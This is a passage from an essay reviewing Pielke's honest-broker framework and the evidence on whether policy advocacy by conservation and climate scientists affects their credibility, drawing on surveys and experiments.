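As a *pure scientist*, you take no interest in the visitor's decision about where to eat and hand him the US government's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. As a *science arbiter*, you answer whatever he asks, like a hotel concierge. If he wants to know who serves lobster by the water, you name three or four places. As an *issue advocate*, you try to send him to a particular restaurant. In a 2015 talk reported by the Island Institute in Maine, Pielke used McDonald's as the example, and the visitor might wonder whether you owned shares in the company or had a nephew working there. As an *honest broker*, you tell him about all the restaurants in town and let him choose.

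Pielke defines the broker by an effort to "expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice", so that decision-makers can narrow it again using their own values. *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, his later introduction to the scheme, gives travel websites such as Expedia as a real example, because they show people what they could do without telling them what they should do.

The fifth role is the *stealth issue advocate*, who advocates while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter. In the restaurant story, you might give the visitor the dietary guidelines and remark that the evidence strongly favours fish, without mentioning that your brother owns the only fish restaurant. Even if everything you said about fish were true, the visitor would have been better off with the open plug for McDonald's, because he would have known to discount it. Pielke describes stealth advocates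 as trying to "swim in a sea of politics without getting wet". He is also wary of scientists who call themselves "science communicators" and say they only want to raise the quality of debate, because he thinks people who haven't considered which role they are playing easily become stealth advocates.

Lackey's complaint about normative science is similar, but Pielke partly blames the expectation that scientists should keep science separate from its uses. He argues that this expectation gives them a strong incentive to present advocacy as pure science or arbitration. If he is right, a strict norm against advocacy could produce more hidden advocacy, and we would expect less of it where open advocacy is respectable. But Scott and colleagues counted loaded language in six journals and found the most in *Conservation Biology*, and most of the journal's readers they surveyed approved of advocacy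 in its papers. This is weak evidence against Pielke because the count didn't separate hidden from open advocacy, but he doesn't have much evidence for his claim either.

### Pines above a town

In *The case for policy-relevant conservation science*, Rose (2014) describes a problem that suits the scheme well. In South Africa, invasive trees such as the Monterey pine threaten native plants and use up water in the catchments that supply people. Suppose an official asks an ecologist what to do about the pines on the mountain above a town.

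- *Pure scientist*: she sends him her paper on how much water pines use.
- *Science arbiter*: he asks how much more water would reach the reservoir if crews felled every pine. She gives him an estimate and a margin of error, and doesn't say whether to do it.
- *Issue advocate*: she urges him to clear the mountain.
- *Honest broker*: she and some colleagues give him a list. He could clear the whole mountain, clear only the stream banks, keep the timber plantations but stop seedlings from spreading, enlarge the reservoir and leave the trees alone, or do nothing. For each option they estimate the effects on water, native plants, jobs and the budget.
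- *Stealth advocate*: she cares mostly about the native flowers, but tells him that the water shortage requires clearing the mountain. She doesn't mention that clearing the stream banks would save most of the water.

The example shows why Pielke separates the arbiter from the broker. The arbiter answers only the question she is asked, so if the official never thinks of the stream banks, her honest answer still leaves him choosing between felling every tree and felling none.

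The scientists who worked on the real problem were advocates. They had little influence at first, then persuaded the government to start a removal programme by arguing that it would also improve people's lives and reduce inequality. By 2012 the programme, Working for Water, employed about 25,000 people on 300 projects, including some of the country's poorest. But real cases often mix the roles, and these scientists arguably expanded the government's options too, because officials probably hadn't been considering a jobs scheme that also cleared pines.

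Rose's other example is more awkward. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British charity, had campaigned for years without success to end the European trade in wild birds because of its cruelty and its effect on wild populations. Then an imported parrot died, apparently of bird flu. A former RSPB conservation director recalls that the charity saw a chance to win for reasons "completely different from those that had motivated the RSPB for so long". It argued that the trade endangered human health, and the European Union soon banned it.

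Everyone knew the society wanted a ban, so it wasn't a stealth advocate in the usual sense. But the argument it used was not its real reason. With a cheap border test for bird flu, officials might have kept the trade, and the society would still have opposed it. Rose recommends this sort of reframing, and says scientists can use it alongside the argument that nature matters for its own sake. *Honest advocacy for nature*, a later paper on persuasive storytelling in conservation, admits that framing science to suit policy makers blurs the line between advocacy and brokering. An ecologist who wants to avoid blurring that line could give the flu argument and add that she would want the ban anyway.

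### Tornado politics and abortion politics

Pielke's rule for choosing a role comes from a thought experiment. Fifty people are in an auditorium when someone shouts that a tornado is coming. They all want to live, so once they know where the tornado is and how fast it is moving, the decision is easy. The same fifty people then have to decide whether to allow abortion in their community. They may learn a good deal about foetal development, but no amount of research will bring the two sides together. Pielke concludes in the chapter on *Values* that science plays a different role when people share values and uncertainty is low than when values conflict and uncertainty is high.

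The rule has two steps:

1. If the people involved share the relevant values *and* uncertainty is low, be a pure scientist or, if someone needs answers, a science arbiter.
2. If either condition fails, decide whether you want to narrow the choice. If you do, be an open issue advocate. If you don't, be an honest broker.

In *Devaluing Science*, a 2007 review of the book in The New Atlantis, the law professor Jonathan Adler adds that science can settle a decision only when there are also few options.

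Pielke thinks trouble starts when scientists treat abortion politics as tornado politics, because people then present their political preferences as claims about the facts. His main example is the dispute over *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg argued that environmentalists were too gloomy. *Scientific American* printed a set of attacks on the book under a headline about science defending itself. Pielke says it was really one political perspective defending itself against another. That seems partly unfair. The reviewer in *American Scientist* points out that one of the critics, John Holdren, described exposing Lomborg's errors as a scientific duty, and correcting a mistake is not in itself stealth advocacy. It becomes stealth advocacy when the critic implies that Lomborg's errors mean we ought to cut emissions.

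*Stealth advocacy in ecology and conservation biology*, a 2023 paper in the journal *Biological Conservation*, applied the rule to two of the field's main subjects, non-native species and species at risk. Both contain cases of each kind. If rats are eating seabird chicks on an uninhabited island, hardly anyone will object to killing the rats, and a biologist can explain how to do it. Non-native trout in a mountain lake are different, because anglers like the trout and other people would rather have the frogs. With species at risk, people may disagree bitterly about closing a particular sawmill to save a particular owl, even though almost everybody says they are against extinction. That general agreement can make the issue look like tornado politics. But the rule depends on whether people agree about the things a particular decision would trade off, and in conservation they usually don't,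 so most disputes that reach a legislature belong in the second step.

Scientists also disagree about which kind of case they are in. In 2024 Pereyra and colleagues reviewed the introductions of 300 papers on the ecological effects of non-native species, scored how each one framed the species, and accused the field of bias against them. In a reply, *Systematic and persistent bias against invasion science*, Simberloff, Cuthbert and colleagues (2024) called the review subjective. As evidence of consensus, they cited a report, approved by 143 states, from IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity.

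Approval by 143 states is a poor test of whether papers are biased, because governments could share the bias. But it is relevant to Pielke's rule, which depends on whether people share values. It shows that governments agree that harmful invasions are bad, though a biologist can't infer from it whether the people around her lake want the trout gone.

The rule also assumes that scientists are free to choose their role, and Adler criticises Pielke for overlooking how often the role is set by law. Under the US Clean Air Act, once the Environmental Protection Agency finds that a pollutant endangers health, regulation must follow, even if it isn't a sensible way to deal with the problem. People who dislike the regulation therefore attack the finding. The Endangered Species Act works in a similar way, as the quarrel over Preble's meadow jumping mouse showed. A government biologist who is legally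 required to determine whether a mouse is endangered can't respond with a range of policy options. She has to act as an arbiter in a dispute full of conflicting values, where Pielke thinks arbiters do badly. Adler's point suggests changing the law so that a finding no longer determines the policy, but an individual scientist can't do that.

### Who writes the menu?

The obvious objection to honest brokers is that someone has to choose which options to present. Grundmann writes that brokers of every kind select options and suggest courses of action, so it makes little sense to restrict experts to widening the range of options. He also dislikes the word "honest" because it could imply that people in the other roles are dishonest. In the conservation debate, Garrard et al. complain that people distinguish brokers from advocates by portraying brokers as neutral.

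Pielke replies that people get too caught up on the word "honest", and that what matters is the commitment to clarifying what is possible. *Finding the balance between science and values in public engagement* explains that, in his view, choosing only some options in advance involves value judgements, so the broker should present every option.

But nobody can present every option. The ecologist with the pines left out moving the town. She could rightly say that nobody would accept it, but that is a judgement about politics. She also chose which effects to estimate, and included water, plants, jobs and money but not the enjoyment of people who walk in the shade of the pines. A broker even has to choose which option to list first, as Expedia does with flights.

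I don't think this objection is fatal, any more than the objection that a reported probability depends on the scientist's model. An official with five of the six sensible options is still much freer than one with a single recommendation. An incomplete list is also easy to fix, because a walker can write in about the shade and the ecologist can add a column. A fairly good test of whether she is a broker is whether she will add a good option that she personally dislikes and estimate its effects as carefully as she did for the others.

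Nelson and Vucetich would still call her an advocate, because her assessment can help some policies and hurt others. For example, if the table shows that clearing the stream banks saves most of the water at a fifth of the cost, the official will probably reject the plan to clear the whole mountain. Pielke can accept this because the official would be acting on his own wish to save money. An official who cared more about native flowers could use the same table to defend the bigger plan.

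The reviewer in American Scientist has a different complaint, that the public is sometimes better off with fewer options. In 1984 a British commission chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed allowing scientists to experiment on human embryos up to fourteen days old. Both sides could accept the limit, and the reviewer thinks it served science and the public well. A longer list of options might have prolonged the fight. The reviewer also argues that issues can move from one kind of politics to the other as people learn more, so scientists shouldn't assume that a value conflict is permanent.

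Warnock's commission successfully narrowed the choice, but it did so openly, and the government had set it up to make recommendations. That makes it a respectable issue advocate in Pielke's terms. Its example doesn't justify a biologist narrowing the choice by leaving things out of a briefing.

### Can one person be an honest broker?

Pielke writes that it is "really difficult" for any one person to be an arbiter or a broker on a political issue, because experts disagree about what the science shows, everyone has biases, and hardly anyone knows everything relevant. An ecologist who knows about pines, for example, probably doesn't know about reservoirs or municipal bonds. He thinks committees do both jobs best, ideally ones that are legitimate, authoritative and well connected to policy makers. Adler reports that Pielke has bodies such as the US National Academies in mind.

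In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested*, a 2008 review in Issues in Science and Technology, Bruce Smith doubts that the honest broker exists. He calls someone with no institutional interest, agenda or predisposing values "a unicorn". He also notices that Pielke suggests broad committees as a protection against stealth advocacy, yet accuses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which is already a broad committee, of stealth advocacy. So breadth isn't enough. A committee of ecologists, economists and engineers who all want a dam removed may produce a worse set of options than one honest ecologist who knows she doesn't understand electricity well enough. It helps to have members who want different things and can each insist on adding a missing option.

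Some organisations try to work as professional brokers. *Supporting Scientific Advice through a Boundary Organization* quotes a researcher at one of them, OST, who called the organisation "an opportunity expert, not a content expert". OST tries to broaden the questions that scientists and officials ask. *Knowledge brokers at the science–policy interface*, a 2025 paper on biosecurity and environmental management, treats brokering as work that several kinds of groups now do, and examines the incentives that connect them with researchers and officials. A broker who depends on an agency for next year's contract may be slow to list an option the agency strongly dislikes.

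Smith ends with a story that suggests brokers may be less necessary than Pielke thinks. At a Washington conference in 2003, he asked the Republican and Democratic staff directors of a congressional science committee whom they turned to most often for scientific advice. Both said their favourite lobbyist. They said lobbyists understand what Congress needs, answer quickly and present both sides fairly, because a lobbyist who misleads them will lose his reputation.

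Pielke partly agrees, since he says brokers are sometimes unnecessary when advocacy groups together cover the range of options. This works when every side has rich, well-organised groups. It works less well for the pines, where the timber company has a lobbyist but the people who would get jobs clearing trees don't. A lobbyist's reputation also protects a client much better against false statements than against the omission of options that no lobbyist has a reason to mention.

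An individual scientist's practical choices are usually to answer factual questions, advocate openly, or contribute to a set of policy options that someone else is assembling. Smith thinks Pielke is inherently suspicious of open advocacy. But in his book's last chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke (2007) writes that issue advocates have "a noble role in any democracy", and he worries that they crowd out honest brokers. He tells his students that he doesn't care which role they choose, though he advises against stealth advocacy.

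### Officials who ignore the menu

Reed Noss's more basic objection is that giving policy makers a menu of options assumes they understand the science and act for the public. If the official with the pines owns shares in the timber company, he can read the whole table and still pick whatever suits the company. If he doesn't understand the table, he may pick at random.

Noss is right that brokering depends on the person it serves. But the other roles have the same weakness, since a corrupt official can ignore a recommendation as easily as a list of options. A published list may even be more useful against him, because a journalist can use it to show that he turned down a cheaper option that would have saved more water. The broker is also partly responsible for informing an ignorant official, since a list he can't understand doesn't clarify his choices. The objection is strongest when officials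 reliably serve a few powerful groups and voters can't do much about it. Then a scientist has a good reason to become an advocate and address the public directly, which Pielke's rule allows.

### The thoughtful partisan

The Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom offered another alternative to neutrality and campaigning, which *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans* (Dotson, 2022) compares with Pielke's scheme. Lindblom thought that no analyst has enough time, information or freedom from values to work out what is in the public interest, and that all analysis serves somebody. He wanted analysts to admit this and be "thoughtful partisans". The thoughtful partisan takes a side openly, as Pielke's advocate does, but doesn't try to narrow the public's choice. She uses her expertise to find arrangements that her side wants and its opponents can accept.

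This rests on a different picture of politics. Pielke's broker gives options to a decision-maker, who picks one. Lindblom thought that groups often settle things by adjusting to each other, sometimes without any official making an authoritative decision. Dotson's example is the ban on CFCs, where Sherwood Rowland's warnings mattered, but so did the development of substitutes. Some firms had begun to phase out CFCs under public pressure, and Greenpeace hired engineers to develop a refrigerator coolant without them. By the time governments agreed to bans, substitutes had made the bans much easier to accept.

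Dotson's best example is the Toxics Use Reduction Institute in Massachusetts. Firms in the state pay fees for using toxic chemicals, but a fee alone might tempt them to hide what they use or switch to a lesser-known chemical that is just as harmful. The institute's scientists help firms find and adopt safer, affordable replacements. They can do this without first proving how dangerous each chemical is, a step that usually stalls regulators and companies.

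The scientists who helped create Working for Water look more like thoughtful partisans than like any of the roles in Pielke's table. They wanted the pines gone, and they found a way to remove them that a government worried about poverty also wanted. This role is attractive for conservation biologists because it lets them be open about their values and still be useful to people who don't share them.

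But it only works when a deal is possible. Engineers could invent another coolant, but Lackey's bird has no substitute, and if it needs the whole forest, somebody has to lose. Dotson also concedes that mutual adjustment tends to produce small steps, though he replies that decades of calls for radical climate action haven't produced large ones either. That's fair, but small steps may be too slow for a species that has ten years left. The role also overlaps with Pielke's, since he too wants brokers to invent "choices previously unseen". The main difference is that Lindblom's partisan discloses which side she was on when she invented them.

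### Does IPBES manage it?

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) is the closest thing conservation has to an official honest broker. Ninety-four countries set it up in 2012. Member governments choose the subjects, IPBES experts assess the published research on them, and the governments then approve a summary for policy makers. The reports are supposed to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which is close to Pielke's definition of a broker.

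An external review credited IPBES with seven assessments between 2014 and 2018 and considerable achievements in advancing knowledge, despite a small budget and too much to do. It is harder to judge whether IPBES has kept to the formula.

A good test is the IPBES "nexus" assessment, which covers the links between biodiversity, water, food, health and climate. *Highlights from IPBES 11*, by the British ecologists' professional body CIEEM, lists some of its key messages: options already exist for managing all five sustainably, but governments make this harder when they handle each one separately. The annual funding gap is put at $0.3 to 1 trillion for biodiversity, and a further $4 trillion for the UN's related development goals.

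The first message is ordinary brokering. Whether the funding gap is a prescription depends on how one reads it. A gap is the distance from a target, so someone who doesn't accept the target can deny that the gap exists. Stated conditionally, the message would be that if governments want to meet their goals, they need this much more money. Even Lackey could accept that, since governments have adopted such goals themselves. But a complete menu of options would also include spending less and losing more species, along with what people would gain from the money saved. A finance minister might well want to see that option, but it is hard to imagine IPBES offering it.

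CIEEM treats the IPBES reports as tools for advocacy, calling them an essential part of how "we can continue to push Governments" towards a more biodiverse future. IPBES can't control how other people use its work, and campaigners can use even an honest table of options. Still, if a report's warmest supporters want to push governments, a government that doesn't want to be pushed may suspect that its authors want the same.

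The formula is harder to defend now that IPBES also assesses "transformative change", by which it means reorganising whole societies, including their goals and values. Gustafsson and Hysing, in *IPBES as a transformative agent*, argue that this work makes IPBES itself an agent of change, and warn that this could undermine its credibility, relevance and legitimacy. Their worry seems right. A panel can plausibly say that it prescribes nothing when it advises on how to reach a government's goals, but much less plausibly when it advises on which goals and values people should have.

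Laurans, Rankovic and Lapeyre, in *IPBES*, propose taking seriously the platform's claim to be policy-relevant and examining the platform as a political actor. They would ask what changes it is likely to bring about and which arguments over political and economic choices it can start. This fits Pielke's view that experts should understand the politics they are entering. It needn't conflict with the platform's commitment not to be policy-prescriptive, since a report can start an argument about farm subsidies by showing who gains and loses under each alternative.

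Government approval gives IPBES reports an authority that no group of professors could give them, and a minister can't easily dismiss a summary her own country has accepted. But it also lets governments weaken or remove findings they dislike before anyone else sees the final version. Critics of honest brokers usually object that the experts' values will determine which options are presented. At IPBES, governments help to decide this too, and an option that would embarrass enough of them may be left out.

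## Does advocacy cost scientists their credibility?

Lackey expects people to lose trust in scientists who mix policy preferences with their data. Nelson and Vucetich think honest advocates are unlikely to lose credibility, at least among colleagues. Surveys and experiments since about 2000 don't fully support either side. Most people don't think less of a scientist for recommending a policy, and sometimes they think slightly better of the scientist. They do think less of scientists who display a party allegiance, and Americans thought less of one who wanted to make flu shots compulsory. But nearly all the experiments tested the general public on climate or health, so they are a poor guide to how a county commissioner or a logger will react to an owl biologist.

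### What people say they want

The earliest good evidence comes from the Pacific Northwest, where people had spent the 1990s fighting over old forests and the spotted owl. In *Advocacy and Credibility of Ecological Scientists in Resource Decisionmaking*, Lach, List and colleagues (2003) asked which roles ecologists should play in managing natural resources such as forests, and what affects their credibility in those roles. Garrard et al. cite this study for the view that poorly substantiated advocacy, rather than advocacy as such, is the main risk to a scientist's credibility.

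The same team gave detailed figures in *The role of scientists in the environmental policy process* (Steel, List and colleagues, 2004). In late 1999 and early 2000 they surveyed 155 ecologists, 167 managers from state and federal agencies, 119 members of environmental and industry groups, and 198 members of the "attentive public" (people who had, for example, spoken at a hearing or commented on a plan). Response rates were between 60% and 82% in every group.

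| Scientists should... | Scientists agreeing | Managers agreeing | Interest groups agreeing | Attentive public agreeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| only report results | 39% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| interpret results for others | 87% | 78% | 76% | 68% |
| work with managers to integrate results into decisions | 77% | 90% | 84% | 83% |
| actively advocate policies they prefer | 16% | 8% | 46% | 36% |
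| make the decisions | 4% | 7% | 26% | 21% |

Scientists were much warier of advocacy than the attentive public was. Managers, who have to use the scientists' advice, liked advocacy least. This seems to support Lackey, but Steel and colleagues suggest that managers may object because they regard policy as their own job. In that case, a manager could resent a biologist for telling him how to run his forest and still trust her owl counts.

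*Science and Scientists in the U.S. Environmental Policy Process*, by Steel, Lach and Warner, reports a 2007 national survey that found a similar order. Respondents rated the same statement about advocacy from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The 1,605 members of the general public averaged 3.37, interest groups 3.23, scientists 2.95 and managers 2.75. The public was mildly in favour and managers were mildly against. Scientists in the earlier Northwest survey had averaged 2.20, but they came from one region with an unusually bitter forest dispute, so the difference doesn't show that scientists had changed their minds.

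Among the public in both surveys, the people who believed most firmly in objective science, as measured by statements such as "Science provides objective knowledge about the world", also supported advocacy by scientists most strongly. This is surprising, because people who see science as objective might want scientists kept out of politics. Steel and colleagues think these people support advocacy because they trust scientists to keep personal agendas out of their advice.

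If that is the explanation, some of the public's support for advocacy could be fragile. A man may want biologists to recommend forest policies because he assumes their recommendations rest only on data. If he learns that a biologist wants a logging ban mainly because she loves owls, he may feel misled, even though she never hid her reason. Lackey's worry about audiences who can't separate facts from preferences would then apply to people who say they welcome advocacy.

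These surveys asked about scientists in general, and people often approve of something in general that they dislike when it affects them. People also differ in how much they trust scientists before any advocacy begins. Steel, Lach and Satyal, in *Ideology and scientific credibility*, added 973 members of the general public in Oregon and Washington to the Northwest survey. Liberals averaged 3.93 out of 5 and conservatives 2.68 when asked whether scientists are more objective than others involved in resource decisions. Conservatives were also much more likely to think that people without scientific training could make valid judgements about the same things from experience.

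The ecologists in the survey were much more liberal than the general public, averaging 2.84 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), compared with the public's 4.36. So a conservative logger who suspects that the owl biologist doesn't share his politics is probably right, whether or not she recommends anything.

### Expertise, honesty and goodwill

Horton, Peterson and colleagues (2015), in *Credibility and advocacy in conservation science*, follow Aristotle in dividing credibility into expertise (specialised knowledge), trustworthiness (being honest and unbiased) and goodwill (caring about other people's welfare). They stress that a scientist's credibility varies with what each audience expects of her.

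Horton and colleagues give the example of the golden-cheeked warbler, an endangered songbird in the US. When officials are deciding on the bird's legal status, a biologist mostly needs to show expertise. But ranchers whose land the government has designated as critical habitat want to know whether she cares what happens to ranchers, and they probably don't doubt her knowledge of warblers. Horton and colleagues think she should show goodwill first. They think arriving as an advocate would probably be completely inappropriate, though the ranchers might accept her as an adviser.

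Conservation scientists seem to neglect goodwill. Horton and colleagues analysed the summaries of 136 publications from 1976 to 2012 on the tension between science and advocacy. On average, 40% of the text they coded concerned expertise and 34% trustworthiness, but only 8% concerned goodwill. They also found far more about risks to scientists' credibility (51%) than about risks to biodiversity (11%). Their choice of publications probably explains part of that gap, since work about advocacy can be expected to discuss reputations.

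Horton and colleagues are less careful about the climate scientist James Hansen and the economist Mark Jaccard, who chose to be arrested at climate protests. They write that the arrests strengthened public recognition that scientists can advocate without losing credibility. This may be true, but they analysed publications, so they had no evidence of how the public reacted.

The division into parts matters for interpreting the experiments, because several of them use the same nine-item questionnaire. Respondents rate how far a scientist is:

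- expert, competent and intelligent
- trustworthy, honest and sincere
- sensitive, concerned about society and caring about society

The researchers average the nine ratings into one credibility score. None of the items measures whether readers see the scientist as impartial, which is Lackey's main concern. Suppose a biologist recommends a logging ban, and readers rate her 0.6 points higher on each of the last three items and the same as before on the other six. Her credibility score rises by 3 × 0.6 ÷ 9 = 0.2 points, even if every reader now thinks she is biased.

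*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cologna et al. (2021) found that active advocacy made a hypothetical climate scientist seem less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy. The scientist was also more likely to be seen as acting in society's interest. Whether this scientist lost credibility depends on whether the audience wanted someone impartial or someone who cared about society's interest.

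### Nuclear power and flu shots

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University ran the first well-known experiment on this question, published in 2017. They showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts in which he promoted an interview about his work. The mildest post reported a recent finding about carbon dioxide. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of a range of policies, called for action without naming any, or argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power stations.

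The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, by one of Kotcher's co-authors, reports that only the post in which Wilson argued for building more nuclear power stations hurt his credibility. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* reports that the damage was slight. The respondents' opinion of scientists as a whole barely changed.

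Readers found Wilson just as credible in a post that called for action as in one that set out the merits of several policies. The second post comes close to honest brokering, so on this evidence scientists don't gain public credibility by acting as brokers instead of advocates. Pielke could accept this, because he recommends brokers mainly for giving people more choice.

It's unclear why nuclear power was different. The post about coal also named a specific policy, so specificity alone can't explain it. Perhaps people disliked nuclear power. IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change* quotes another possibility from Kotcher's paper, that some people wrongly believe nuclear power is a major cause of climate change. They would doubt a climate scientist who offered it as a solution.

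If so, Wilson lost credibility because he seemed to be mistaken, and advocacy had little to do with it. He might have lost just as much by stating, without recommending anything, that nuclear power stations emit very little carbon dioxide. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed to test a post that stated only the unwelcome fact. Biologists face the same problem when they tell anglers that the trout they like are wiping out the frogs. The anglers may resent the finding itself, so keeping quiet about policy won't necessarily protect the biologists' credibility.

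Several of the same researchers then tested the effect of controversy directly in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017). They showed 2,453 Americans part of a newspaper article by Dr Wilson, who was now an expert on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the dangers, another added a fairly uncontroversial proposal, and another added a more controversial one. The table gives the change in his credibility, on an eight-point scale, compared with the version that made no proposal. It uses the revised figures from *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), which the team issued after finding errors in its data.

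| Topic | Milder proposal | Change | More controversial proposal | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flu | Signs about hand washing | +0.22 | Compulsory yearly flu shots | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | Warning labels | −0.05 | Restrictions on medical use | −0.17 |
| Severe weather | Weather alerts | +0.28 | Limits on coastal development | +0.26 |
| Climate change | Tax rebates for solar panels | +0.30 | Binding regulation | −0.01 |

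Only the changes of at least 0.26 in either direction were statistically significant, so three of the eight proposals raised Wilson's credibility, one lowered it, and four had no clear effect.

Controversy doesn't explain the pattern very well. Respondents rated the controversial climate proposal almost as controversial as compulsory flu shots (3.51 against 3.64 out of 5), but advocating it didn't hurt the scientist's credibility. Beall and colleagues suggest that flu shots felt more personal. A compulsory shot would affect every respondent's body, whereas most people don't own coastal land or plan to buy any.

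Beall and colleagues also asked why people thought Wilson had written the article. When he proposed compulsory flu shots, respondents were less likely to think he wanted to serve the public and more likely to think his political views had motivated him. The belief that he wanted to serve the public went with higher credibility on every topic. The belief that he had political motives made no measurable difference on any of them, and people who thought he was trying to persuade them found him as credible as others did, or more so. (The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, though, so people may have attributed good motives to Wilson because they already found him credible.)

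One of the questions about motives, which asked whether Wilson had wanted to give *impartial* information, partly fills the gap in the nine-item questionnaire. On a seven-point scale, agreement fell by 0.68 when he proposed compulsory flu shots and by 0.43 when he proposed restricting medical marijuana. The marijuana proposal had no significant effect on his overall credibility score, so anyone looking only at that score would have missed the drop in perceived impartiality. None of the milder proposals made him seem significantly less impartial.

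This is fairly good evidence for a limited version of Lackey's claim. When scientists recommend a contentious law, some people start to doubt their neutrality. But those people don't necessarily think the scientists are less competent or honest, and scientists who recommend weather alerts or hand-washing signs run little risk of losing credibility.

Both experiments could easily have missed small losses. Each had about 200 people per version, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 standard deviations or more. On Beall and colleagues' scale that is about 0.4 points, roughly the size of the flu-shot effect. A rough calculation from their figures puts the true effect of the marijuana proposal anywhere between a loss of about 0.45 points and a gain of about 0.1. "No significant effect" here means that a large loss is unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible.

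The setting was also artificial, because nobody in either experiment heard an opponent reply to Wilson. A biologist who recommends a logging ban at a hearing can expect the timber company's lawyer to ask who funds her. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed Kotcher's results but warned scientists not to treat them as "a green light" to say anything without considering the repercussions.

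### The professor who removed his garden tiles

The most favourable result for advocates comes from an experiment by van Sebille and colleagues. In January 2025 they showed 996 Dutch adults one of two versions of a short text on gardens and city temperatures by a fictional professor, Ben van Weel. In both versions, Van Weel wrote that trees, grass and ponds keep a city cooler than tiles do. In the advocate's version, he added that he had removed the tiles from his own garden, told readers to "get rid of those garden tiles!" and said that the government should do more to encourage green gardens. The researchers based the two versions on Pielke's science arbiter and issue advocate.

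Van Sebille and colleagues found that readers rated the advocate slightly more credible. Average scores for the different versions were between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7, and the study's statistics imply that advocacy added about 0.16 points. The clearest gain was on the item "sensitive", and there was no significant difference in perceived expertise, competence or trustworthiness. Readers were also just as likely to think that the text rested on scientific research. This is some evidence against Lackey's fear that readers who notice a preference will start to doubt the data, although few readers in this study had a reason to doubt the data.

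Van Weel may have gained credibility from his gardening rather than his advocacy. The advocate's version included both his recommendations and the personal story, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Van Sebille and colleagues cite Attari et al. (2016), who found that climate scientists lose a good deal of credibility if people hear that they have large carbon footprints. A professor who has dug up his own patio looks sincere, and Van Weel might have looked just as sincere if he had told the story without recommending anything.

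By Lackey's definition, the experiment compared stronger advocacy with mild advocacy rather than with neutral text. Both versions had the headline "Removing all tiles from Dutch gardens is good for climate", and his list of words for scientists to avoid includes "good". To test his advice, someone would have to compare "good for climate" with "lowers the temperature by about half a degree".

Preference between the advocate and the arbiter also varied slightly with concern about climate change. The most concerned people preferred the advocate, but this preference weakened as concern fell, and the least concerned rated the arbiter higher. The Dutch respondents were fairly concerned on average, so they rated the advocate higher overall. A more sceptical population might have rated the arbiter higher, even if people with the same level of concern reacted the same way to the same text.

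Advocacy also didn't achieve much. Readers of the advocate's text generally felt no more inclined to do something about their gardens. The only significant difference was a small one among people whose gardens were already mostly green.

Advice about people's own behaviour can also backfire. In *"Don't Tell Me What to Do"*, Palm et al. (2020) found that Americans trusted climate scientists less after reading messages suggesting that people change their behaviour. Van Weel also told his readers what to do, but they liked him for it. He asked them for an afternoon's work in the garden, which he had already done himself. The studies were also done in different countries and differ in several other ways, so it's hard to know which difference mattered.

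### Party politics

The largest losses of credibility come from displays of party allegiance, which neither Kotcher nor Beall tested. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2025) found that 44% of nearly 98,000 US academics on Twitter between 2016 and 2022 took a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality. Only 7% of other American users did.

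They then showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics, with political posts based on real ones, and repeated the experiment with another 2,000. Respondents found the politically neutral scientists most credible, and the others lost more credibility the stronger their posts were.

| Scientist's apparent politics | Credibility compared with a neutral scientist | Willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
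| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −42% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | −4.5% |
| Strong Democrat | −11% | −10.7% |

For comparison, the flu-shot proposal lowered Dr Wilson's credibility by about 7% of the average score. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that recommending even a very unpopular policy harms a scientist's credibility about as much as looking like a moderate partisan, and much less than looking like a strong Republican.

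The respondents' own politics explain much of this. Democrats trusted neutral and Democratic scientists about equally, but trusted Republican ones less. Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists and lost confidence in Democratic ones. The phrase "cost of political expression" is therefore a little misleading, because a scientist who posts political views may keep or even gain credibility with people who share them while losing it with people who don't. That is still a serious problem for a wildlife biologist, who needs both ranchers and birdwatchers to believe her.

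A sample of 135 international journalists rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones. They rated Democratic scientists about 5% less credible, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Alabrese and colleagues attribute the gap between the two parties to the large number of liberals in the sample, since the conservative journalists showed the opposite bias. The journalists were also 40% less likely to include a Republican scientist's opinion piece in a newsletter. So a scientist's political posts can affect whether the public hears from her, as well as whether it believes her.

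Displaying a party allegiance is different from advocating a policy. A biologist can recommend protecting a marsh without revealing how she votes, and duck hunters may agree with her. But on some subjects, people guess a scientist's party anyway. In another part of the study, Alabrese and colleagues tested how people judged economists who only shared research on a politically charged topic. Republicans found the economists less credible if the research conflicted with Republican views, even when the economists gave no sign of supporting a party, while Democrats found economists more credible for sharing research that fit Democratic views.

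An economist who follows Lackey's advice and shares a finding without recommending anything can still lose part of her audience. In Kotcher's experiment, too, conservatives found Dr Wilson less credible than liberals did whether or not he advocated anything. Neutral wording can't remove this distrust, though it may stop scientists from making it worse.

Scientists seem to overestimate the danger to their credibility, however. When Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists to predict the loss of credibility, the scientists expected a larger one than the experiment found. Many also said they hesitated to share political views online. Some scientists may therefore be keeping quiet about policies they could recommend with little harm to their credibility, because they fear a penalty that mostly falls on open partisans.

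### Why the results differ

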